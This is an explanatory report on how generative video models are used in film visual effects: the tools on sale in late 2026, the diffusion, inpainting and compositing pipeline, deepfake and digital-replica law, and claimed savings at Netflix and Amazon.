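# Generative video tools in film and visual effects, and what their legitimate uses mean for regulation

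## Generative video, visual effects and the regulatory question

A generative video model is an AI model that produces or alters moving images from text, images, video or other inputs. For example, OpenAI's *Sora System Card*, a safety document from December 2024, describes a model that takes text, images and video and generates a new video. Most such systems are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. For film crews, the ability to alter existing footage matters at least as much as the ability to generate new footage. A user can type a sentence and get a shot of a street in the rain, or supply a filmed shot of a dry street and ask for rain.

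Filmmakers altered footage long before AI. Visual effects (VFX) are images that artists make or alter outside of filming and then combine with live-action footage. The plate is the filmed footage to which they add an effect, and compositing is combining separate image layers into one finished shot. Most of this happens in post-production, which covers all work on a film after shooting, including editing, sound and colour. Generative models make some of this work cheaper. They also let someone with no training do to a classmate or a politician roughly what an effects house does to a consenting actor, which is why lawmakers have taken an interest.

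### Where a model enters a film

Directors first use models in planning, to make concept pictures, storyboards and rough versions of a scene that help a crew decide what to build and shoot. According to 钛媒体's *Kling 4.0发布，可灵AI的估值凭什么反超母体快手？* (2026), a Chinese business report, the South Korean director Kim Sung-su began the short film *Worm Train* by using the Chinese video model Kling for visual development, and had the desired images within two days. But the model could not make the insects look as if they had weight when they slammed into train passengers, and Kim got those shots only by redoing them with a preview of the next version. Kim showed the film at the Busan festival in partnership with Kling, so the story also serves as advertising. Still, planning images and finished shots are harder to separate when the same tool makes both.

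A model can also alter footage that has already been shot. Film Studio, which the AI video company Topview launched in November 2026, gives a fair picture of the options. In *'World's First' Hybrid Film Production Platform Debuts*, Priestley (2026) reports that users can move the lights in a shot after filming, add and position extras, change the weather or time of day, replace a green screen with a background, and generate new camera angles. This list is the vendor's own, so it is unclear how well the features work on difficult shots. Topview's chief executive, Jensen Wu, said the product starts from real actors because Hollywood has resisted fully generated films, whose revenue comes largely from YouTube.

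Sometimes the model generates the whole shot, without a filmed plate. The best-known case is a collapsing building in the Argentine Netflix series *The Eternaut* (2025). Longer work is coming. The Busan festival also presented a 105-minute animated feature by Li Wei, made with technical support from Kling.

The last use is dubbing, in which the model changes an actor's mouth to match dialogue in another language. Kling 4.0 offers this for several languages (gen-ai.news, *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync*, 2026). The edit is small, but it makes a real person appear to say words they never said.

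### Deepfakes, digital replicas and synthetic performers

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that would falsely appear authentic. *As Digital Replicas Improve, Legal Issues Grow* (Rosenfeld and Chamusco, 2026) describes one that unsettled Hollywood. The Irish filmmaker Ruairi Robinson typed a two-line prompt into Seedance 2.0, a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance, and got a 15-second video of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt in a rooftop fistfight.

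A digital replica is a realistic computer-made version of a real person's face, body or voice, whether or not it fools anyone. *Deepfakes* (Binker Cosen, Rothman and colleagues, 2026), a symposium issue of a Columbia Law School journal, includes an example. Makena Binker Cosen, a lawyer, arranged for her phone to ring in the middle of her talk and had a replica of herself fill in while she took the call. She had built it in days, on a tight budget and with amateur knowledge.

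A synthetic performer is a realistic AI-made character that does not replicate any identifiable real person. The usual example is Tilly Norwood, an "actress" that a London production company presented to the film industry in September 2025.

The categories overlap. The rooftop clip contains two digital replicas, and it is a deepfake to the extent that a viewer would take it for real footage. Legal definitions also differ on two points that matter for film. Some require that the material deceive or be likely to deceive, while others require only that a real person be identifiable. Some cover only people, while the EU's AI Act also covers objects, places, entities and events. Convincing AI-generated footage of a real building collapsing could therefore count as a deepfake under the EU definition, but it would not be a digital replica under the American bills and statutes that use that term.

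### From a 1987 short to finished television footage

Computer-made likenesses long predate the current debate about them. In 1987, a short film featuring synthetic versions of Marilyn Monroe and Humphrey Bogart, both long dead, premiered at an engineering convention in Canada. By 1993, the legal scholar Joseph Beard had published an article on the "digital resurrection" of deceased entertainers, according to a footnote in Binker Cosen and colleagues.

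Studios adopted the idea slowly, because each likeness needed a large and expensive crew. *Rogue One* (2016) included a digital double of Peter Cushing, who died in 1994. For *The Irishman* (2019), effects artists de-aged Robert De Niro, Al Pacino and Joe Pesci, altering their filmed faces to look decades younger.

In late 2017, videos began to spread online in which anonymous users had put the faces of famous actresses and singers onto the bodies of pornographic performers. The word "deepfake" probably comes from the name of a Reddit user who posted such material. The harm to the women shown had nothing to do with cinema, but effects houses were already paid to do the same thing, replacing one face with another frame by frame and matching the light. Skills also moved from deepfakes into film. A series of fake Tom Cruise videos went viral on TikTok in 2021, and Metaphysic, the company that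 grew out of them, later made Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look young again in *Here* (2024).

Models that generate video outright followed. The American developer Runway (2025) calls its 2023 model, Gen-1, the first of these open to the public. OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the company described that model as the moment when video generation first seemed to work, in part because objects had begun to persist when they passed out of view. Sora 2 added synchronised dialogue and sound effects in September 2025. By then, 38 years after the Monroe and Bogart short, Netflix had put generated footage into a finished series.

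### The tools on sale in late 2026

The market has turned over quickly, so any list needs a date. This one describes the position at the start of December 2026.

ByteDance now sells Seedance 2.5, and its launch post, ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), names film and advertising as fields that the editing features should serve. Google's newest model is Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. Users can revise a clip through a series of instructions without starting over, and people without a subscription get some of the features through other Google apps, according to Oberoi's *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). Google also cut the price by 30%, according to its own announcement, Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). Google DeepMind's page for the older model, *Veo 3.1*, was still up in November. Seedance 2.5 and Kling 4.0 generate up to 30 seconds at a time and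 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash up to 15, all with sound.

There are also many cheaper rivals. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a Chinese comparison test from mid-November, puts the lowest price for Vidu Q4 Preview at 0.09 yuan per second, roughly one US cent. It also reports that working users complain of a lead character whose face changes between shots, shop signs full of garbled characters, and noodles that twist in impossible ways. These complaints help balance the favorable impression given by launch videos.

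| Model | Company | Position at the start of December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | On sale since 31 July 2026 | ByteDance Seed |
| Kling 4.0 | Kling, a Kuaishou subsidiary | Full release on 15 October 2026 | 钛媒体 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | On sale since 5 November 2026 | Oberoi |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | Still on offer in November 2026 | Google DeepMind |
| Gen-4.5 | Runway | On sale since 1 December 2025 | Runway |
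| Vidu Q4 Preview | Shengshu | Released on 8 October 2026 | DoNews |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | Available in November 2026 | DoNews |
| Sora 2 | OpenAI | App and website closed on 26 April 2026 | OpenAI |

Companies often sell video tools they did not develop. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* shows that the company offers Seedance, Kling and Gemini Omni models alongside its own. Since September 2026, a plug-in has also made Runway's tools available in DaVinci Resolve, a standard program for editing and colour work. A film editor may therefore use Seedance, a ByteDance model, without dealing with ByteDance.

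Some tools also have no seller who could switch them off. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) summarises a November ranking in which human viewers compared clips without knowing which model had made them. At least one model in the top three was open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machines.

Sora is the one prominent generative video tool to have been withdrawn. When OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026, AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) recalled that the app had raised alarms in Hollywood and elsewhere. But OpenAI explained the decision by citing focus and resources, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) pointed to the large amount of computing power that Sora used. OpenAI set a later date, 24 September, for ending developers' access, according to its *What to know about the Sora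 discontinuation*. Some of the demand for Sora moved to Chinese platforms, as 杨 reported in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*.

Sora may also come back. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* first reported this in October, and 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) relayed the details. OpenAI was in talks to let a start-up adapt the model for professional filmmakers. The start-up's founders include former studio head Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead Sora. The two sides had not agreed on whether the start-up would get the model's weights.

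### What lawmakers have to decide

A film production can replace faces in video to put a star's face on a stunt performer, with contracts from both, while an abuser can use the technique to put a colleague's face into pornography. The software may be identical and the results equally realistic, so a court cannot distinguish the two uses by the technique or the picture quality.

A rule therefore has to attach to something else, or accept that it will catch both. Lawmakers have four main candidates:

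- the tool, and those who develop or supply it
- the person shown, whose consent the rule can require
- the label, which tells viewers that footage is synthetic
- the harmful act, such as fraud or the publication of sexual images without consent

Legislatures have acted before the question is settled. Rosenfeld and Chamusco count 47 US states that have enacted laws on deepfakes since 2019, with most of the laws passed in 2024 and 2025. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, complains in Binker Cosen and colleagues that legislators, in their rush, have treated different kinds of fake as the same. She would sort them by whether the person shown authorised the fake and whether it deceives the public into thinking it is an authentic recording.

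The question about authorisation is easy to apply to film, because productions already use contracts. The question about deception is harder, because effects artists generally want the audience not to notice their work, and Rothman thinks that even an authorised deepfake does harm if it deceives the public. She also warns about fakes that are authorised only on paper, through a broad licence or an agent's signature, without the actual knowledge of the person depicted.

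The interests of the groups trying to influence regulation only partly align. Studios want protection against outsiders who copy their films and stars, but they also want to keep portraying real people without permission, as films about true events always have. Benjamin Sheffner, a Motion Picture Association lawyer writing in a personal capacity in Binker Cosen and colleagues, argues that likeness rights belong in advertising and merchandise, not in films. Performers and their American union, SAG-AFTRA, want consent and payment for every replica, and limits on synthetic performers who could take their roles. Effects workers want a say in how studios introduce the tools and some job security, since models can now do routine parts of their work. Independent filmmakers want to keep cheap access to shots they couldn't otherwise afford, under rules that a production without a lawyer can follow.

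Campaigners for strict limits want developers to be held responsible for what their tools make possible. *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) includes an objection from civil-society critics that the people Sora had harmed were left without redress when it closed. Civil-liberties critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, want narrow laws against specific harms because they expect broad laws to lead to the removal of parody, commentary and news along with abusive content.

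## Making a visual effects shot with a generative model

Suppose a crew films an actress walking down a wet street at dusk for a story set in 1970. The take is good, but a modern delivery van is parked at the kerb and reflected in a puddle. The shot lasts five seconds, or 120 frames at the usual 24 frames a second. Artists have long removed such objects by painting over them frame by frame or covering them with a patch of wall from elsewhere in the footage. A generative model can produce the wall behind the van from a mask and a short description, though most of the work comes before and after that step.

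### Filming the plate and masking the van

The cheapest fix is to move the van and film a few more seconds of the same view without it. If the camera is on a tripod, the artist can then paste in the real background. If the camera moves during the shot, or nobody can find the van's owner, the artist has to make the background.

The artist starts with a mask, a black-and-white picture for each frame, with the value 1 where the model may change the original footage and 0 where it should leave it alone. The model then generates only the masked part so that it fits what surrounds it, which is called inpainting. The artist doesn't have to trace an object by hand to mask it. *VOID* (Motamed, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) presents a removal system from Netflix and Sofia University in which the user clicks on an object a few times and a segmentation model outlines it in every frame.

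How much to mask is less obvious. If the mask covers only the van, the reflection may stay in the puddle. If it covers half the street, the model regenerates the kerb and perhaps the actress's feet, which needed no change. Motamed and colleagues use a mask with four levels: the object, the area that its removal would affect, the overlap between the two, and everything else. The overlap matters when, for example, a child catches a ball. With the child gone, the ball should fall through the space where the child stood, so the model has to clear that space and put a falling ball in it. A vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text, predicts the affected areas. When the team trained a version with a cruder mask, an AI judge's average score for the results fell from 26.1 to 23.4 out of 30.

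### Adding depth, motion and reference pictures

A prompt such as "empty street, brick wall, 1970" could describe many different walls, but the wall in the shot must line up with the bricks on either side. Artists therefore use conditioning, or steering a model's output with extra inputs. A depth map gives the distance of each point from the camera, a motion path sets how things move, and a reference picture, perhaps a location scout's still, shows how the wall should look.

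Each kind of input used to need its own video model. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *VACE*, a project at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, put them into a single format:

V = [T; F; M]

T is the text prompt, F is a sequence of frames, and M is a sequence of masks of the same size. To remove the van, the artist puts the plate in F and marks the van in M. To build a shot from a depth map, the artist puts the map in F as a grey video and sets M to 1 everywhere, since every pixel has to change. A reference picture goes in front of the other frames with a mask of zeros, which marks it to be kept. The software then splits the frames into F × M, the pixels to change, and F × (1 − M), the pixels to keep, and gives the model both.

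Jiang and colleagues tested this on 480 samples covering 12 tasks, with people rating the results from 1 to 5. VACE averaged 3.23 on shots built from depth maps, against 2.40 for the best of three older methods, and 3.18 against 2.06 on shots that followed a human pose. The results were closer for inpainting, where VACE scored higher on automatic measures but the raters slightly preferred ProPainter, an older tool made for inpainting, by 3.11 to 3.00. That difference is probably too small to mean much, but it is a reason to distrust automatic scores when nobody has also looked at the results.

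Conditioning can also come from ordinary 3D graphics. Suppose the director now wants the street at night. *LightCrafter* (Guo, Litman and colleagues, 2026) estimates the shape and materials of a filmed scene, renders a rough version under the new light with conventional software, and uses a diffusion model to turn that render into a realistic video. The render already contains the new lighting, so the model only has to fix the render's faults, such as jagged shadows and holes. To the team's surprise, the render alone beat much of the earlier work on relighting. So a lot of the control in this AI effect comes from techniques that effects houses already had.

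### How the model generates the missing part

Five seconds of video at 1280 by 720 pixels contain about 332 million colour values, too many for a model to process directly. An encoder compresses the video into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent representation, and a decoder later turns the result back into pixels. In CogVideoX, an open model that several of these projects build on, each position in the grid covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels across four frames, so the five-second clip becomes about 432,000 positions, each holding a short list of numbers.

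During training, the software takes the latent version of a real video, x₀, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

xₜ = aₜ x₀ + sₜ ε

The step t sets the proportions of video and noise. At early steps aₜ is close to 1 and sₜ is close to 0, so the video is nearly clean, and by the last step it is almost all noise. For example, if aₜ = 0.8 and sₜ = 0.6, a latent value of 0.5 mixed with a noise value of −1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

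The network, N, receives the noisy video, the step and the conditioning c, and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts its parameters to make the average squared error small:

loss = average of ‖N(xₜ, t, c) − ε‖²

Guo and colleagues use this loss, with the rough render as c. Many newer models instead predict a combination of the noise and the clean video, which works similarly.

A good prediction of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean video, because the first equation can run backwards:

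estimate of x₀ = (xₜ − sₜ N) / aₜ

If the network predicts noise of −0.9 in the example above, the estimate is (−0.2 + 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.425, close to the true value of 0.5. To generate a new video, the software starts from pure noise, estimates the clean video this way, mixes the estimate with a little less noise than before, and repeats. The early steps determine the layout, and the later steps fill in the detail.

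The software usually makes the conditioning count for more than it did in training. It runs the network with the prompt and again without it, then exaggerates the difference:

guided N = N(without prompt) + w × [N(with prompt) − N(without prompt)]

With w = 6, a prediction of 0.2 without the prompt and one of 0.3 with it combine to give 0.8. A higher w makes the output follow the prompt more closely, but too high a value tends to make the picture look harsh and oversaturated.

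So far nothing confines the change to the van. One method works even with a model that nobody trained for inpainting. At every step, the software overwrites the area outside the mask with the plate, after adding the right amount of noise to it:

xₜ ← m xₜ + (1 − m)(aₜ p₀ + sₜ ε)

Here p₀ is the latent version of the plate and m is the mask. The generated wall stays where m is 1, and the plate replaces the model's output where m is 0. VACE takes the other common approach and trains the network with the mask and the kept pixels as inputs, so it learns to extend the surroundings into the hole. This tends to give a better join, but nothing in the training loss forces the kept area to stay exactly the same.

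Motion can enter through the noise itself. Normally each frame starts from fresh noise that has nothing to do with the noise in the frame before. Burgert, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Go-with-the-Flow*, a project led from Netflix's Eyeline Studios, move the noise from frame to frame along the optical flow, a field of arrows that gives each pixel's movement. If the reference camera pans left, the noise moves with the picture, and a model fine-tuned on such noise generates a pan. Within any one frame the noise is still ordinary random noise, so picture quality does not suffer much. The user can weaken the effect by mixing in fresh noise ζ:

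Q ← [(1 − γ)Q + γζ] / √[(1 − γ)² + γ²]

Q is the moving noise, and the division keeps its overall strength constant. When γ is near 0, the video follows the motion closely, and when γ is near 1, the video does not follow it. The team used values between 0.5 and 0.7 when a user had roughly dragged an object across the screen, and lower values to copy motion from another video. Moving the noise takes about two milliseconds for a frame of 1024 by 1024 pixels, which is 26 times faster than a leading earlier method. In a test with 40 people, participants chose the method's results 82% of the time for dragged objects and 90% of the time for a camera circling a subject. The test compared it only with other research methods, so the result does not show how it compares with an animator's work.

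Length is another constraint. The version of CogVideoX that Guo and colleagues use handles 49 frames at a time, or about two seconds. For longer shots, they process clips that overlap by 12 frames and average the noise predictions in the overlap, so the 120-frame street shot would need three clips. The leading commercial models have limits of up to 30 seconds and can generate a five-second shot in a single clip.

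### Selecting a version

Each run starts from different random noise and produces a different wall, so the artist generates several and picks one. Dean (2026) reports in *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* that Kévin Mendiboure made the short film *Catacombs* alone, with 3,229 generations in 242 hours, or one every four and a half minutes on average. Removing a van should take far fewer attempts because the plate already determines most of the picture.

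Some faults show only in motion. Flicker is a jump in brightness or texture from one frame to the next, so a wall that looks perfect in a still can shimmer when the shot plays. *FlashRelight* (2026), a paper on changing the light in filmed portraits, reports that the frame-by-frame methods it compared gave flickering light and an unstable appearance. Two methods built on video models left traces of the original lighting instead.

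A face can also drift, so that the actress looks slightly different by the end of the shot. Editing the van becomes risky when she passes in front of it, because a loose mask will include part of her. Relighting can change a face unintentionally too. *Pixel Cube* (2026) presents a relighting method that can match two actors filmed under different lights, and its user study therefore covered identity as well as lighting and realism. The paper also reports that a version trained only on synthetic data did worse on real footage.

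Wrong physics is harder to fix by generating the shot again. If an artist removes the middle tiles from a line of falling dominoes, an ordinary inpainting model leaves the later tiles falling with nothing to push them. Motamed and colleagues trained VOID on about 6,400 pairs of simulated videos, with and without an object, so that it could learn what would happen if the object weren't there. In their tests, a balloon floated up once the person holding it was removed, although the training videos contained no floating objects. Objects that had to move in a new way still tended to bend or stretch. To help them keep their shape, VOID can run a second time with noise that follows the motion from the first run, as in Go-with-the-Flow.

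In Netflix's own study, 25 people each looked at five edits and chose the best of seven versions of each. They picked VOID 64.8% of the time and Runway's commercial editor 18.4%. The lead is clear, but it rests on 125 choices, and many of the clips showed events VOID was made for, such as collisions and falling objects. An AI judge from Google also scored VOID higher on physics, at 3.66 out of 5 to Runway's 2.61, though Runway's pictures were slightly sharper. VOID's clips still last only a few seconds, and the team wants to increase their resolution.

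*BeyondMasks* (Ekin, Sanli and colleagues, 2026) measures how well removal methods erase an object's effects on the scene, such as the reflection in the puddle, along with the object itself. The researchers filmed 90 scenes from a tripod, once with an object and once without it, and made 90 more pairs with Google's Veo 3. The masks covered only the object, so a removal method had to find its shadow, reflection or steam unaided. An AI judge scored each result separately for removing the object and for removing its effects.

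Eight of the ten methods scored lower on removing an object's effects than on removing the object itself. The best, EffectErase, got 4.0 for the object and 3.2 for the effects. Averaged over the six strongest methods, the effects score was 2.5 for shadows, 2.4 for reflections, 2.1 for physical traces such as ripples and footprints, and 2.0 for steam. DiffuEraser matched the pixels of the true background best but ranked only fourth at removing the effects, so a video can score well on pixel match and still contain the removed object's shadow. The judge's scores agreed with people's ratings almost as well as people agreed with one another. But half of the "true" backgrounds came from a video model, and the real ones were all shot with a still camera, so the benchmark leaves out the moving shots where a production most needs help.

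VACE, the general-purpose editor, scored poorly here, with 1.8 for the object and 1.7 for its effects. One remedy is to train the model further on the specific task. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) trains a small version of VACE for removal, with a loss weighted to reduce leftover shadows and reflections.

Other faults appear at or beyond the edge of the mask. *From Understanding to Erasing* (2026) had raters penalise visible seams, mismatched colours and material that bled across the boundary, which an effects supervisor also looks for. The hardest changes to spot are plausible ones, such as a window that moves slightly or a shop sign with one letter changed.

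A new camera angle makes checking harder still, because much of the picture may have no counterpart in the plate. In *Hybrid Cinematography* (2026), seven filmmakers with four to fifteen years' experience looked at a take filmed from the side and a front view that a model had made from it, and placed pins where they thought the model had to invent something. For the street shot, a front view might require the model to invent half of the actress's face, and only someone who knows her could say whether it was right.

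### Repairing and compositing

The artist rarely finds one version that is right throughout. To repair the shot, the artist typically takes the wall from one version and the pavement from another, masks a bad patch again and regenerates it, or paints over the few frames where the bricks jump. If the puddle is wrong in every version, it may be quicker to build the reflection by hand, flipping the finished wall upside down and distorting it to match the water.

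Next comes compositing. For each pixel in each frame, the software calculates

C = αF + (1 − α)B

F is the new layer (here, the generated wall), B is the plate, and C is the finished pixel. The value α sets how much of the new layer shows, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). It is 1 in the middle of the patch and falls gradually to 0 at the edge, which hides the join.

This formula also solves much of the problem of changes outside the mask. A model returns a whole frame, and even the parts it was meant to keep lose some detail in the encoder and decoder. Compositing discards those parts. Wherever α is 0, including on the actress's face, the finished pixel is exactly the one the camera recorded.

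The sum only looks right if the numbers represent real amounts of light. Suppose a strand of hair covers half of a pixel and a street lamp fills the rest. On a scale where a white sheet of paper has a brightness of 1, the hair is 0.2 and the lamp is 10. The mixed pixel should be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.1, which is still very bright. If the file caps brightness at 1, the lamp is stored as 1, the mixed pixel comes out at 0.6, and the hair gets a dull grey outline.

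Then the artist matches the grain. Film stock and camera sensors leave a fine random texture that changes in every frame, while generated images are often too smooth or have a texture of their own. The artist measures the grain in the plate, removes any such texture from the patch, and adds new grain of the same size and strength. The artist also matches the colour, because a wall that is slightly too blue in the shadows will stand out once the colourist darkens the scene.

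### The delivery gap

A full 4K cinema frame measures 4096 by 2160 pixels. Effects houses commonly work in 16-bit files, with two bytes for each of the three colours in a pixel. VACE's larger version, from 2025, supports up to 720p, or 1280 by 720 pixels, and standard video uses 8 bits per colour. For the five-second street shot, without compression, the difference looks like this:

| | 4K, 16-bit | 720p, 8-bit |
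|---|---|---|
| Pixels per frame | 8,847,360 | 921,600 |
| Bytes per pixel | 6 | 3 |
| Size of one frame | 53.1 MB | 2.8 MB |
| Size of 120 frames | 6.37 GB | 0.33 GB |

The film file is about 19 times larger, with 9.6 times as many pixels and twice as much data in each. Software can enlarge the small picture, but it has to make up the extra detail, which can bring back the flicker the artist removed. If the van fits within 1280 by 720 pixels, the artist can avoid enlarging anything by cropping that area out of the 4K plate, running the model on the crop, and putting the patch back. A fully generated shot has to be enlarged, which helps explain why small repairs suit these models better than whole scenes.

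Colour depth is a separate problem. *HDR Video Generation via Latent Alignment with Logarithmic Encoding* (Korem, Oumoumad and colleagues, 2026) points out that video models learn mostly from web video stored in 8 bits, where white paper and the sun both have the maximum value of 255. A film camera records the difference between them. This matters when a colourist darkens the shot by three stops, which divides all the light by eight. A lamp that the camera recorded at eight times the brightness of white falls to white, but a generated lamp, which starts at white, falls to an eighth of that and turns grey.

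Giving a model the camera's values directly doesn't work, because its encoder expects a narrow range. *Generating HDR Video from SDR Video* (2026) reports severe artefacts from trying it. Korem and colleagues, most of them at the software company Lightricks, first squeeze the values with a logarithm. For all but the deepest shadows, the formula is

y = (log₂ x + 9.72) / 17.52

White paper, at x = 1, becomes 0.55, a lamp at 10 becomes 0.74, and a light at 100 becomes 0.93, so all three fit between 0 and 1 and remain distinct. On footage from ARRI cinema cameras, this mapping raised the encoder and decoder's score on a standard measure of picture fidelity from 14.8 to 30.2 decibels. The team then needed only about 300 short synthetic clips to train an add-on that converts ordinary video into 16-bit film files. *Generating HDR Video from SDR Video* instead trains a model to produce the same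 clip at several exposures, which software then merges.

Both methods close part of the gap, but the model has to generate the bright detail missing from the original. The glowing filament that appears inside the street lamp is plausible but invented. That is fine in a fiction film but less acceptable in a documentary.

### How much of the work the model does

Mohsen Mousavi, vice-president for virtual innovation at Netflix's Eyeline and a co-author of Go-with-the-Flow, estimated in October 2026 that generative models can do 60 to 70% of the work. He said that in film the last 30% is what matters, according to Фильм Про's *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*, a Russian account of his talk in Turin. That part consists of keeping the frames stable so that faces do not drift, reaching the required resolution, and giving the filmmakers full creative control.

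The figure is a rule of thumb from someone whose employer develops these tools, and it isn't clear what it is a percentage of. If it means hours, the savings are large. If it means how close the picture looks to finished, the remaining 30%, such as fixing the last flickering bricks, could take most of the time. The list of what is missing is more useful than the number and matches the research well. The tests of relighting and removal show problems with stability, and the file sizes show the problem with resolution.

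Better models may not by themselves give artists enough control over a shot. According to Фильм Про, Mousavi gave the example of water. Current models give unpredictable results with it, and even a perfectly realistic wave might be wrong, because effects artists often have to break the physics of a liquid to get the shot the director wants. Eyeline is working on tools that would let an artist set the thickness, speed and foam of generated water at chosen moments. The company also avoids making shots from a text prompt alone. It prefers to film actors, sometimes on sparse sets under flat light, and then change the location, crowd, lighting or camera position around the performance.

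### Crowds, vans and faces

Crowd extension, object removal and face replacement look like separate techniques, and effects houses have often given them to different specialists. In a model such as VACE they differ only in the inputs:

| Edit | Frames supplied | Area to change | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd extension | A stadium with one full stand | The empty stands | A prompt describing the crowd |
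| Object removal | The street with the van | The van, its shadow and its reflection | A prompt describing the empty street |
| Face replacement | A stunt performer's take | The performer's face | Reference pictures of the star |

In all three, the encoder compresses the frames, the network removes noise step by step, and the mask limits where the picture may change. The model can use the same trained parameters for each. Jiang and colleagues include reference faces among their 12 test tasks, alongside inpainting and depth, and show a combination of inputs they call "swap anything". An abuser who puts a colleague's face into a sexual video uses the method in the third row of the table with different pictures, and can run it at home because VACE is open-source.

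A law that singled out the use of a reference picture of a face would exempt removing a van, but it would cover the stunt shot and miss a good deal of abuse. The Cruise and Pitt fight, for example, came from a two-line prompt. A fake nude can also be made by changing only the clothed part of a picture and leaving the victim's real face untouched, which is technically much the same kind of inpainting as removing the van. A definition broad enough to include that would also cover most digital clean-up in film.

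Some software has only one use, such as an app that only undresses people in photographs. A statute can easily describe that app by its purpose and the pictures it produces. A definition based only on its mechanism would also cover the tool that removed the van. The model receives text, frames and masks, none of which show whether the person pictured consented or what the user will do with the video.

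## What productions have gained, and who bears the cost

Claims about the savings from generative video usually compare the price a production paid with the price it avoided. The avoided price is an estimate, and the saving is as large as claimed only if the production would otherwise have paid it.

Suppose an effects house quotes $500,000 for a collapsing bridge, and the production makes a usable one with a generative model for $50,000. The production could advertise the bridge as 90% cheaper whether or not it would have accepted the quote. If it would have accepted, it has saved $450,000 and the effects house has lost a job. If it would have cut the bridge from the script, it has spent an extra $50,000 and gained a shot, and no effects artist has lost work over it.

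A real saving usually means that someone lost work. When a production uses generative video for a shot it would otherwise never have made, there is usually neither a saving nor lost work. Executives often claim a large saving and also say the production couldn't have afforded the shot any other way. Those claims are hard to reconcile, so a lawmaker who hears both should ask which one applies.

Claimed time savings also depend on which steps are counted. A model can return a clip in minutes, but artists may then need weeks to repair and composite it. Nearly all the public figures come from filmmakers or their software vendors, because outsiders rarely see the budgets.

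### A collapsing building and 17 minutes of history

In July 2025, Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that a building collapse in *The Eternaut* was the first finished AI footage in a Netflix original. According to Engadget's *Netflix is already using generative AI in its original shows*, he said the creators had completed the sequence ten times faster than they could have with traditional tools. A few months later, Kevin Baillie, head of studio at Netflix's Eyeline, which worked on the shot, told TheWrap that Eyeline had budgeted the sequence and found that traditional methods would have cost about ten times more.

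The claims about time and cost are separate, though the matching number makes them easy to confuse. Ten artists working for one week cost about as much as one artist working for ten weeks, but they finish ten times sooner. A method can therefore save time without saving money, or the reverse.

Eyeline is well placed to estimate the traditional price because it worked on the series with Scanline, a long-established effects house that Netflix also owns. But it has a reason to make its new methods look good, and the ratio may leave out the cost of developing them. Baillie said that Eyeline used commercial video models with a workflow that had taken a couple of years to refine. A production that licensed the same models without that experience might do worse.

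The saving is mostly hypothetical, though. By Baillie's account, the series had already committed its whole budget and had ten days left, and Sarandos said the cost would not have been feasible for a show of that size, so the realistic alternative was a smaller scene or none. The trade outlet IBC quotes Sarandos as saying that AI can make films and series "better, not just cheaper", and "better" seems the more accurate word for *The Eternaut*. It is also hard to identify an effects artist who lost work because of the shot. The filmmakers had gone to Eyeline and Scanline, so an effects studio was involved, although Engadget presented the shot as a substitute for hiring one.

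On its earnings call in July 2026, Netflix (2026) reported a smaller gain on much more footage. Sarandos said the 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced" material in *The American Experiment* were produced "twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options". *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) describes a five-part series with Martin Sheen as the voice of George Washington. The "previous options" could be computer graphics or costumed actors on a field, which have very different prices. Sarandos also said the tools had expanded the series in ways that weren't feasible before, so some of the 17 minutes may be material that Netflix would not otherwise have produced.

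The difference between the two cases isn't surprising if a model speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a share p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / k]

If Mohsen Mousavi's estimate of 60 to 70% is a share of hours, and the model does that share ten times faster, then the whole job goes 2.4 times faster, using the midpoint of 65%. Even if the model did its share instantly, the job would go only 2.9 times faster. To make a job ten times faster, a model has to take over at least 90% of it. That is believable for one shot of falling masonry, where simulating the debris used to take much of the time, but it would be a mistake to assume the same speedup for a whole series.

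The effect on a total budget is smaller still. A series that spends a fifth of its budget on effects and halves that spending cuts its total costs by a tenth.

Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) also counts roughly 300 titles that had used generative workflows in 2026, mostly in post-production. The count covers everything from concept pictures to final delivery, so a film with one repaired background may count as much as a series with hundreds of generated shots. This makes it a better measure of how common the tools have become than of how much they save. In the same letter, Netflix wrote that some productions would have had to leave out key shots without the technology. Its examples were *The American Experiment*, *Glory* from India and *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil, which used the tools for complex sequences such as larger crowds and historical battles.

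### Shot counts and budgets at Amazon

Amazon's biblical drama *House of David* is unusual in having public counts of its AI shots. The first season used AI in 73 of its 850 effects shots, or about 9%, according to *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life*, a post on a class blog at UBC's Allard law school. For the second season, TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2* gives a figure of 350 to 400 AI shots. Jon Erwin, the series' creator, said there was no budget to film some of the battles and locations, and described the cost of the AI shots as "minuscule" compared with traditional effects.

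Jeff Thomas, who directed two episodes of the second season, said that each episode cost less than $5 million, although studios had assumed the show would need $12 million to $15 million, according to the Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*. His claim implies a saving of at least 58%. Erwin declined to disclose the budget.

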